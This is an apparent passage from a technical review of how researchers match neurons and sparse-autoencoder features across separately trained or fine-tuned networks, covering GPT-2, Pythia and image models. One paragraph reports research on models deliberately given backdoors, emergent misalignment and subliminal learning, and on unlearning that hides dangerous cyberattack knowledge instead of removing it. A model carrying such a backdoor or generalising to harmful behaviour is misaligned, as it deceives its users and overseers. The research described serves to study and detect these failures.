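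Counting duplicates could even be misleading here. Kumar and colleagues gave both networks the same layered architecture by replacing the evolved network's layer-skipping connections with chains of neurons that pass a value on unchanged. All the neurons in a chain have the same response vector, and the evolved network contains only 24 distinct patterns. A similarity search would therefore find many duplicates in this tidy network and probably far fewer in the fractured one.

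Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that the trained network is just as orderly as the evolved one when we look at combinations of neurons. They also examined the activations using principal component analysis. When they changed many weights at once in random directions, the trained skull still broke, while the evolved one varied in meaningful ways.

It is less clear how far the result extends to language models. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 gets both right. GPT-3 could also have used a single adding procedure that received worse information about the animals, so behaviour alone can't show whether the procedures were separate.

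According to a follow-up paper, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Kumar and colleagues' argument would explain why networks fail on unfamiliar data, forget old skills when they learn new ones and give wrong answers with confidence. Another follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), studies the forgetting problem, partly with networks from Picbreeder.

### Testing a suspected duplicate

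The most direct test is to merge two neurons and measure how much the network's output or loss changes. Exact copies merge without any change, as the section on weights showed. For near-copies, suppose we delete neuron 2 and add its output weights $\mathbf a_2$ to those of neuron 1. The error on an input $\mathbf x$ is

$$\mathbf a_2\big(f(\mathbf w_1\cdot\mathbf x+b_1)-f(\mathbf w_2\cdot\mathbf x+b_2)\big)$$

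The error is small if the neurons have similar input weights and biases, but also if $\mathbf a_2$ is small. In the second case, the merge succeeds because neuron 2 had little effect.

Srinivas and Babu used this reasoning in *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They repeatedly merged the pair of neurons whose merging had the smallest expected error, which they estimated from the weights alone. They removed up to 85% of the parameters of a network for handwritten digits and about 35% of AlexNet's without much loss of accuracy.

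*Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (Chen, Zhou and Yan, 2024) presents Iterative Feature Merging, which also merges neurons without data or retraining. For each pair of neurons, it adds the squared distance between their input weights to the squared distance between their output weights, and it merges the closest pair first. The merged neuron gets the sum of the input weights and the average of the output weights. For two identical ReLU neurons without biases, this doubles the activation and leaves the output weights unchanged, so the total contribution stays the same.

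On CIFAR-10, merging neurons reduced the image classifier VGG16 to 23% of its parameters, while its accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%. On ImageNet, merging could remove only about 5% of the parameters of VGG networks and 10% of ResNet50's, which fits the absence of clones there. Of two versions of ResNet50, the more accurate one also lost accuracy faster as its neurons were merged. Networks seem to have many interchangeable neurons only when the task is easy for their size.

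The distance used by Chen and colleagues misses some duplicates. The toy neurons A and B merge exactly, but their output weights, (0, 3) and (0, −2), are far apart. The distance can also pair neurons that do nothing, since two neurons with weights near zero are always close together. In one VGG16 layer, the smallest distance was about 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, which could mean a perfect copy or two dead neurons. But some of the merged groups clearly responded to features such as the wheels or cabins of trucks.

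Removing neurons helps tell these cases apart. The table shows how an output changes in four invented examples. In the first three, both neurons have an activation of 1. In the last, the second neuron is a backup that activates only if the first is removed.

| Pair and output weights | Remove first | Remove second | Remove both | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, 1 and 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
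| Opposing copies, 3 and −2 | −3 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Unused neurons, 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main neuron and backup, 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

A harmless merge is good evidence of duplication only if removing a neuron without compensation does harm. When one neuron backs up another, removing either alone has no effect, so each seems unnecessary, but removing both does damage. The backup is not a duplicate in the usual sense, because it is silent while the main neuron works. A search by responses would therefore not pair them. Gurnee and colleagues warn that redundant paths like these complicate studies that remove one component at a time.

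Researchers often look for backup by checking whether removing two neurons does more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone. This can happen without any backup if we measure harm as the increase in loss. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and two neurons each add 2 to the score of the correct one. The loss is 0.02 with both neurons, 0.13 with one and 0.69 with neither. Removing one neuron raises the loss by 0.11 and removing both raises it by 0.67, three times the sum of the separate increases, even though the neurons' contributions to the score just add up. The correct token's score falls by 2 when one neuron is removed and by 4 when both are, so it is better to compare the scores before the model turns them into probabilities.

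Finally, we can compare the two neurons' downstream effects. For neurons in the same layer, this mostly means comparing their output weights, since the same later components can read both. Neurons in different layers need a more detailed test. Gurnee and colleagues deleted one neuron's contribution from the input of a single attention head, a part of an attention layer, and left everything else unchanged. They found that a neuron in layer 4 of GPT2-medium partly switches off a head in layer 5 by directing its attention to the beginning-of-text token. Repeating the deletion with a suspected duplicate would show whether that neuron affects the same head in the same way.

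## What matches across separately trained networks show

Two networks that start from different random weights are unlikely to learn the same neuron unless the data or the training task favours it. Matches between them therefore show which functions single neurons tend to learn regardless of the starting weights. Researchers have found such matches in both image and language models, but most neurons have no close match, and the share that do gets smaller as networks grow.

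### Early searches

In 2015, Li and colleagues compared image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Some neurons had a close one-to-one match in another network. Others could be predicted only from a weighted sum of several neurons, which worked best in the early layers. Some had no good counterpart. The networks seemed to share small subspaces (each made up of all the weighted sums of a few neurons) but to divide them among individual neurons differently.

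*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) looked for matching sets of neurons in separately trained image classifiers. Two sets matched if weighted sums of the neurons in each could reproduce every neuron in the other within a chosen error. The networks had "very low similarity" by this measure, but the measure is strict. Even an allowed error of 30% of the length of a neuron's response vector requires the weighted sum to explain 91% of that neuron's variance, so two layers could share much of their information and still have few matching sets.

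Other researchers used matches to decide which neurons to study. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, ranked the neurons of translation models by their highest correlation with any neuron in another model. Removing the top-ranked neurons hurt the translations much more than removing the bottom-ranked ones. Dalvi and colleagues included this kind of ranking in NeuroX, a software toolkit they released around the same time.

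In 2023, *Rosetta Neurons* extended the search to eight image models with different architectures and tasks, including classifiers, image generators and models trained without labels. Neurons for some visual concepts recurred across them, so a match doesn't require a shared architecture or task.

### How many neurons match in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues compared five models with the same architecture and training data that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They expected this to give a rough upper limit on how many neurons match between models that differ more. The table shows how many neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5, meaning that their correlation with their best match in the other models was, on average, more than 0.5 higher than their correlation with the best randomly mixed neuron.

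| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |

(The paper prints 1.23% for GPT2-medium, but the counts give 1.27%.)

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer in larger models, which would explain the difference between the two GPT-2 models. Something about how the GPT-2 and Pythia families learn must also matter, because GPT2-small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons but their shares of universal neurons differ by a factor of three.

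The shares also depend heavily on the cut-off. In the 2025 follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, 11.3% of the neurons in GPT2-small models were universal at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. The follow-up counts more neurons at 0.5 than the original study did, perhaps partly because it compares model a with one other model at a time. Gurnee and colleagues average over four models before applying the cut-off, so a neuron with one unusually good match can still fall below it.

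### What the universal neurons do

Universal neurons are usually off and occasionally very active, and their weights tend to be larger than those of other neurons in the same layer. Weight decay penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably reduce the loss enough to offset the penalty.

To sort these neurons into families, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test labels every token with a yes or no, such as whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label explains:

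$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(\mathbf v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(\mathbf v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(\mathbf v)}$$

Here $\mathbf v$ is the neuron's response vector, $y$ the label, $\beta$ the share of tokens labelled yes and $\sigma^2$ the variance. For a neuron with responses (4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), a label true only for the first two tokens explains 97% of its variance, while a label true for the first four explains 32%.

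The largest family is made up of neurons for single words or parts of words. The tests also found neurons that track a token's position in the text, mostly in the first three layers. Neurons for grammatical features such as plurals, negation and verb forms occur throughout the network. Others respond to a topic or kind of text, and many of these are active on anything that isn't English. The tests probably missed many of these neurons, because topics are harder to label automatically.

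Networks can also be similar in ways that don't depend on matching individual neurons. In all five GPT2-medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a particular set of tokens become common after about the middle of the network. Near the end, they are suddenly outnumbered by neurons that lower the probability of a particular set of tokens. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

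Another example is the pair of neurons in GPT2-medium, one of which makes predictions more certain and the other less certain. Gurnee and colleagues found an even clearer pair in GPT2-small. The neuron that reduces certainty adds a large vector that has almost no direct effect on any token's score. But the model rescales its final vector to a standard size before computing the scores, so the addition shrinks everything else in that vector. If this halves three tokens' scores from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 1, 0), their order stays the same, but the top token's probability falls from 87% to 67%. A researcher could find such a neuron's counterpart in another model without comparing responses, by looking for large output weights that have little direct effect on the scores.

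### When matches appear, and whether they matter

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* examined the five GPT2-small models at 25%, 50% and 75% of training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.6% and then 5.7%. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and in the last two of the twelve layers more than 90% were. Some of the rest may have been so near the cut-off that a small change stopped them from counting as universal.

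Most matches probably form before the first of these checkpoints. Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their seed, using mutual nearest neighbours instead of a cut-off:

| Model | Neurons | Matches after 1,000 steps | After 10,000 | After 143,000 (end) | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 254 | 194 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 630 | 704 | 778 | 12.7% |
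| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 417 | 1,072 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 5,192 | 2,905 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 9,770 | 3,787 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The counts largely settle by step 25,000, about 17% of the way through training. In the two largest models, they peak after 1,000 steps and then fall by more than a third. This may be because the models first learn simple things, such as which words are common, and many neurons pick up the same signals before they specialise.

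The share of neurons that match in Pythia-160M also depends heavily on the matching rule. It is 8.6% when counting mutual nearest neighbours, but only 1.3% with the cut-off used by Gurnee and colleagues. Many of the additional matches must be fairly weak.

Both teams tested whether matched neurons matter more than others by setting their activations to zero. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports that removing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when they were in the first layer, while removing all the non-universal ones changed the predictions little. Taken literally, the second result is hard to believe, because it would mean GPT-2 hardly needs about 94% of its MLP neurons. The paper refers to "control (non-universal) neurons", so the comparison may have used a smaller set of non-universal neurons.

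Dravid and colleagues used a clearer control. They compared removing the 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M that match a neuron in GPT-2 with removing the same number of randomly chosen unmatched neurons from the same layers, repeating the random choice five times. Removing the matched neurons increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, far more than removing the unmatched ones.

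This is good evidence that matched neurons matter more on average, but a few of them could account for much of the damage. Many of the GPT-2 neurons with the largest weights respond to the beginning-of-text token, which attention heads use to switch themselves off. If Pythia has similar neurons, removing them could disrupt the whole model. Removing one family at a time would test this, as would using unmatched neurons with equally large weights as the control.

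### Matches grow more slowly than networks

Dravid and colleagues then compared models from different families. For language, they paired Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 models of similar size, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. For images, they paired image generators with models that analyse images, up to 5 billion parameters. In every pair of families, the number of matches closely follows a power law:

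$$|\mathcal R| = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of matches, $N$ is the average number of neurons in the two models, and $c$ is a constant that differs between pairs of families. The exponent $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and images. At 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls to 40% of what it was. From 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the number of matches grows about tenfold and the share falls to about a fifth. Gurnee and colleagues were therefore right to suspect that universal neurons make up a smaller share of larger models.

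The exponents stay in much the same range under a stricter rule, which counts only neurons with matches in two other families, and a looser one, which accepts pairs in which each neuron is among the other's few nearest neighbours. The looser rule matters because matched neurons often have near-duplicates in their own network. If two networks each contain three copies of a neuron, a search for mutual nearest neighbours may find only one pair. Larger networks might have more copies, which would make the matched share appear to fall faster than it does.

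The comparison across Pythia seeds helps rule out differences in training data as the cause, because all the models were trained on the same data for the same number of steps. Their final counts give an exponent of 0.68.

Changing the model family seems to reduce the number of matches surprisingly little. Pythia-160M has 3,156 matches with a version of itself trained from another seed and 2,672 with GPT-2, or 85% as many, although the two families were trained on different text. The count doesn't measure how close the matches are, so the correlations could still be lower between families.

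Matched neurons can be at different depths. In GPT-2 models with different seeds, a neuron's best match tends to be in a similar layer, so Gurnee and colleagues suggested searching only nearby layers to save computation. But between model families, that search would miss some matches. Dravid and colleagues show one set that connects the first layers of Pythia-160M and OPT-125M with the tenth layer of GPT-2.

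Matches for the image model DINOv2 increase with model size, as expected, but those for its successor, DINOv3, don't increase steadily. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps its internal representations similar to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are arranged across neurons, so the power law may depend on ordinary training methods.

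### A model of limited capacity

To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues assume that networks have more features to represent than neurons, and that features differ greatly in importance. In their model, the $r$-th most important feature has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1.

For each feature, take the neuron that represents it most cleanly. The isolation score $s_r$ is the variance in that neuron's activation due to the feature, divided by the variance due to everything else. With a score of 3, the feature accounts for three quarters of the variance. If two networks each have a neuron with score $s$ for the same feature, and everything else in the two neurons is unrelated, their correlation is

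$$\frac{s}{1+s}$$

A score of 3 therefore gives a correlation of 0.75.

The theory assumes that training isolates features in the most useful way possible within a limited budget:

$$\max_{s_r\ge0}\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so raising a score from 0 to 1 is worth as much as raising it from 1 to 3 or from 3 to 7. The budget is proportional to the number of neurons $N$, because their total variance is proportional to $N$ and each has some noise that the network can't remove. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the amount of noise.

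At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be equally valuable for every feature that receives any. Otherwise, moving some of the budget from one feature to another would improve the total. This means that $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$ is the same for all these features, which gives

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,\qquad s_r=0\quad\text{for } r\ge r_0$$

The budget determines the cut-off rank $r_0$. If $\beta$ is 2 and $\kappa$ is 1, treating the ranks as continuous turns the budget into the equation $N=(r_0-1)^2$. A network with 10,000 neurons then has a cut-off of 101, and a network with 1 million neurons has a cut-off of 1,001. The table shows the correlation we would expect between two networks of the same size:

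| Feature's rank | Score, 10,000 neurons | Correlation | Score, 1 million neurons | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 0.99 | 10,019 | 0.9999 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 0.75 | 400 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

If a match requires a correlation of at least 0.75, the smaller networks share about 50 neurons and the larger ones about 500. A hundred times as many neurons give only ten times as many matches, because much of the extra capacity goes into isolating the top features even more cleanly. In general, the number of matches grows like $N^{1/\beta}$, so the measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

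The exponents are weak support for the theory because nobody has measured $\beta$ independently, and a value above 1 can be chosen to fit any exponent between 0 and 1. Dravid and colleagues also recovered the predicted exponents in simulations, but they built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial neurons. This shows that mutual nearest neighbours can detect such a pattern, not that training produces it. In the theory, a feature's value also depends on how well a single neuron represents it, although later layers can combine many neurons. A more informative test is the theory's other prediction, that matched neurons become cleaner as networks grow while the rest remain mixed.

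### Do matched neurons become more selective?

In language models, Dravid and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each neuron's output weights and the output vector of every token in the vocabulary. They then measured the kurtosis of these similarities, which is high if the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. The average kurtosis of matched neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, while that of unmatched neurons stayed low. This measure favours neurons that promote specific words, so a neuron that cleanly detects medical text but affects a wide range of words could score low.

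For image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether a single visual feature explained the 20 images that most activated a neuron. As model size increased, the share of matched neurons that passed this test rose and the share of unmatched neurons that passed fell. To test its reliability as a judge, GPT-5.4 also predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the five images that shouldn't activate the neuron came from the bottom half of its activations, so they were fairly easy to reject.

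Part of the trend could come from selection. Matched neurons are a smaller share of larger networks, and the top 5% of any group is more extreme than the top 17%. If selectivity followed the same normal distribution at every size, and the matched neurons were always the most selective ones, their average would still rise from 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in the smallest Pythia model to 2.0 in Pythia-410M. Comparing the same percentage of neurons at every size would remove this effect. But selection would also make the unmatched neurons slightly more selective on average as networks grew, so it can't explain why unmatched neurons became less selective in the image models.

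The subject matter of the matched neurons also changes with model size. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that most activated each matched neuron in Pythia and sorted them by source. They scored each source by dividing its share of the passages by its share of the tokens. Code makes up 12% of the tokens, so it would score 2 if 24% of the passages were code. The scores for code and mathematics rose with model size, while those for general prose and conversation fell. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no consistent shift.

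This fits the theory, in which larger networks have room to isolate rarer features. More exposure to code can't be the reason, since all the Pythia models saw the same data. The result for mathematics is narrow because the category contains only one source, DM Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated exercises. Some of these neurons might respond to the format of the exercises instead of the mathematics.

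### Using one matched neuron as a filter

Dravid and colleagues also tested whether a matched neuron has a practical use. They had a language model describe neurons in Pythia-6.9B based on text from the Pile, then picked the matched neuron that responded most strongly to JavaScript. They searched CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages, by averaging this neuron's activation over each function and keeping the highest-scoring functions. They kept about 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection.

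| Method | F1 score | Perplexity on JavaScript after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched JavaScript neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| DSIR, a method that needs JavaScript examples | 0.83 | not reported |
| Asking Pythia-6.9B for the language | 0.98 | not reported |
| Matched JavaScript neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The F1 score is 1 when the selection contains all the JavaScript and nothing else. The last column shows GPT2-1.5B's perplexity on new JavaScript after further training on the selected functions. Before that training, it was 6.73. Even random code brought most of the improvement, but the matched neuron's selection was almost as good as the correctly labelled one. Using the neuron is also twice as fast as asking Pythia, because it is in layer 16 of 32 and the later layers don't have to run.

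The unmatched neuron's low score is striking because the researchers chose it from the same layer by the same rule. It seems to respond to web programming more generally, including PHP. But the comparison covers only one matched neuron, one unmatched neuron and one programming language. Repeating it with a few hundred neurons and many topics would show whether a match in another model reliably predicts how useful a neuron is.

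### Models that share a starting point

We can compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the one in the same position in the original, so no search is needed. Shone and Dunlap do this with models that researchers have deliberately given unwanted behaviours. Some have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Others show emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned during the original training. If so, an existing description of a neuron often remains useful after fine-tuning.

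They also examined models after "unlearning", additional training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods whose effects generalise best appear to work somewhat like a backdoor.

Such comparisons should cover both weights and responses. A neuron whose weights haven't changed can still respond differently if earlier layers send it different inputs. Small weight changes across many neurons can also add up to a large change in behaviour, even if every neuron has a cosine similarity near 1 with its original. After heavy fine-tuning, neurons in the same position may no longer match, so it is also worth finding each neuron's nearest neighbour in the other model and counting how often the two share a position.

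### One rotation between models, but few matching neurons

The small share of matching neurons might suggest that separately trained models represent the world quite differently. The experiments of Cheng and colleagues, in which one model used another's vector for "France", point the other way. For each of 20 pairs of language models, they fitted a single rotation $\mathbf R$ and a scale $s$ between the models' internal vectors:

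$$\hat{\mathbf z}_B=\boldsymbol\mu_B+s\,\mathbf R(\mathbf z_A-\boldsymbol\mu_A)$$

Here $\mathbf z_A$ is the first model's vector for a subject such as France, $\boldsymbol\mu_A$ and $\boldsymbol\mu_B$ are the two models' average vectors, and $\hat{\mathbf z}_B$ is the vector inserted into the second model.

Overfitting can't explain the result, because Cheng and colleagues tested the rotations on subjects they hadn't used for fitting. The transfers succeeded in 34% to 46% of cases for every pair of models, while random rotations and rotations fitted to shuffled data worked at most 2.2% of the time. Testing on new subjects matters here because a rotation in thousands of dimensions has millions of adjustable numbers, and each one was fitted on fewer than 5,000 facts.

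The rotations are also consistent with each other. Rotating vectors from model A to model B and then to model C retained a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating them directly from A to C. A rotation limited to 256 directions in each model kept 74%, so much of what the models share lies in relatively few dimensions. Vectors from another model also recovered 18% of the facts that a model stored but failed to recall.

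These results can hold even if few neurons match, because Cheng and colleagues compare vectors in the residual stream, which contain the combined output of many neurons. Different sets of neurons can add up to the same vector.

Suppose two networks must each add a different vector for France, Germany and Japan. Network 1 has one neuron per country. In network 2, the first neuron fires for France and Germany, the second for Germany and Japan, and the third for France and Japan.

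| Country in the text | Activations in network 1 | Activations in network 2 | Vector added by either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Germany | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Japan | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | (0, 0, 1) |

This works if the neurons in network 2 have output weights (½, ½, −½), (−½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½). For France, the first and third add up to (1, 0, 0), which is what network 1 adds. Later layers therefore receive the same input from both networks, but no neuron in one has a correlation above about 0.71 with any neuron in the other, even if most of the probe inputs mention none of the countries. If a neuron responded to ten equally common countries instead of two, its correlation with a neuron for one of them would be only about 0.32.

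Rotating all the vectors in network 2 and adjusting its weights to match would leave its activations unchanged. A researcher could then recover network 1's vectors with one rotation, but the neurons would match no better than before. One rotation would also work if network 2 had copies of network 1's neurons, and in that case every neuron would have a perfect match. A successful rotation is therefore weak evidence of how many neurons match.

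The theory of Dravid and colleagues allows for the same combination. A feature with an isolation score of zero is still present in the network. It may be spread so thinly over thousands of neurons that it accounts for almost none of the variance in any one of them, but a weighted sum of those neurons can recover it.

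## Whether the single neuron is the right thing to compare

A search for matching neurons works best if each neuron represents one feature. Two neurons that mix unrelated features can match on one feature and differ on the rest, and a feature spread over many neurons has no single counterpart to find. Many researchers have therefore compared learned features instead. But learned features have problems too, and several studies from 2026 argue that neurons mix features less than researchers used to think.

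### Two neurons that share one feature

In the earlier example, one network has a neuron for cats and cars, and another has a neuron for cats and dogs. Suppose 1,000 probe images include 10 each of cats, dogs and cars, and each neuron has an activation of 1 on its two subjects and 0 on everything else. Each neuron then has a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.02 − 0.02² = 0.0196. Both are active on the 10 cat images, so their covariance is 0.01 − 0.02² = 0.0096, and their correlation is 0.0096/0.0196 ≈ 0.49.

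If cats activate both neurons at 3 instead of 1, the correlation rises to 0.90. Most searches would return this pair as a match, although one neuron also detects cars and the other also detects dogs. Leaving out the cat images reveals the mismatch, because the correlation falls to −0.01 while both neurons still fire on other things. If two neurons responded only to cats, leaving out those images would also remove the correlation, but it would remove nearly all of their activity as well.

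Superposition is the usual explanation for such mixing, but not the only possible one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, and each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model has to split its prediction among three tokens whenever A is absent, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always has to split its prediction between two tokens, but the loss falls to ln 2 = 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron.

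Any two of the four features would work equally well. If two networks each picked a pair at random, their neurons would have a correlation of 1 if the pairs were the same (probability 1/6), −1 if the pairs had no features in common (probability 1/6), and 0 if they shared one feature (probability 2/3).

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists further causes, including features that lie at right angles to one another but not along the neurons. A rotation would separate those features, since the network in that case has no more features than neurons. Whatever the cause, the objection still has support. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* described neurons as polysemantic, each contributing to several features depending on the context.

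### Searching learned features instead

A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activation vector $\mathbf x$ by adding up a few directions from a large set:

$$f_i(\mathbf x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf e_i\cdot(\mathbf x-\mathbf b)+c_i\big),\qquad \mathbf x\approx\mathbf b+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\mathbf d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of learned feature $i$, $\mathbf e_i$ contains its input weights, $c_i$ is its bias, and $\mathbf d_i$ is its output direction, a vector of length 1. The vector $\mathbf b$ is a fixed offset. In the standard version, training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which keeps most of them at zero.

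A feature learned by an autoencoder has the same parts as a neuron, so the same searches work. Correlating activations works between any two models that can process the same inputs. Taking the cosine of two output directions needs no probe inputs, but it is only meaningful if both autoencoders reconstruct the same layer of the same model.

These two scores can disagree completely. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two learned features can have the same output direction and never be active together, or have output directions at right angles and always be active together. This can happen even if the autoencoders reconstruct their inputs perfectly. They also define a causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each feature is removed. If the output depends linearly on the layer, the causal similarity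 is the cosine of the two response vectors times the cosine of the two directions' effects on the output.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on each of two one-layer transformers, which had 512 MLP neurons each and differed only in their random seeds. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron.

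This suggests that learned features are easier to match, but each of them had 4,096 possible partners, while each neuron had only 512. A comparison with 512 learned features would be fairer. Repeating the search on untrained transformers would also help, since autoencoders can find features that are easy to describe even in random networks.

The activations of one pair of learned features had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the scores of the tokens in the vocabulary were negatively correlated. Both features fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citations, and both predict the full stop that comes next. Their effects on the other tokens are mostly noise, but there are so many of these tokens that the noise dominates the correlation. Bricken and colleagues got much better agreement by multiplying each feature's activation by its effect on the token that actually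 came next, and correlating these products. The same correction should help when comparing what neurons add to the output.

### How many learned features recur

If learned features are the natural units of a model, analysing the same model twice should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then matched the features one-to-one, once by input weights and once by output directions, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with cosines of at least 0.7.

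Only 42% of the features were shared. The share was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Training more autoencoders only slowly increased the number of features with a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one autoencoder still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The cut-off of 0.7 is strict. Among 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.16, so a cosine of 0.5 is far above chance. But such moderate matches can mean quite different things. In one pair with a cosine of 0.44, one feature responds to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation marks. (Paulo and Belrose chose examples in which one description was accurate and the other poor, so typical pairs may be less different.)

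Many of the unshared features were easy to describe, so a single autoencoder misses features that another would find. The fraction of shared features fell with autoencoder size and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU autoencoders than for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

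Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. The rate is this high partly because their matching rule ignores the input weights, which makes it easier to satisfy. Many features recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with relatively few in between.

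The features that almost never recurred fired less often than the stable ones, and their descriptions were more likely to mention fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable features, even when four times as many were removed to make up for how rarely they fire.

The unstable features didn't recur individually, but the subspaces they span were largely the same from run to run. Suppose three features in one autoencoder have the output directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in another have (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same space, but no feature in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any feature in the other. A search with a cut-off of 0.7 would find no match for any of the six. Rotated neurons cause the same problem, so switching to learned features doesn't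 always avoid it.

The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on samples of different sizes and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. They used much the same rule as Paulo and Belrose. The table shows the percentage of shared features for Gemma-2-2B, where BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens:

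| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

At 25 million tokens and above, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the 500-million-token reference, so good reconstruction is little evidence that another run would find the same features. The percentages may be too high for runs with different seeds. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched features have the same position in both autoencoders, which suggests that both runs started from the same random weights.

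### Split features and near-duplicates

A search within one autoencoder often finds several learned features for what looks like one thing. Bricken and colleagues found this for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for such strings. The one with 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The one with 16,384 had many more, a pattern they call feature splitting.

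Suvorikova and colleagues calculate how splitting a feature affects the scores in an idealised case, where one autoencoder has a single feature and another divides it into parts that share its output direction but are never active together. The parts have a cosine of 1 by direction and 0 by activation, so a search by direction would match them as duplicates but a search by activation would miss them. The activation cosine between the original feature and one of its parts is the square root of the part's share of the total squared activation, which gives 0.71 for a part with half the total and 0.32 for a part with a tenth.

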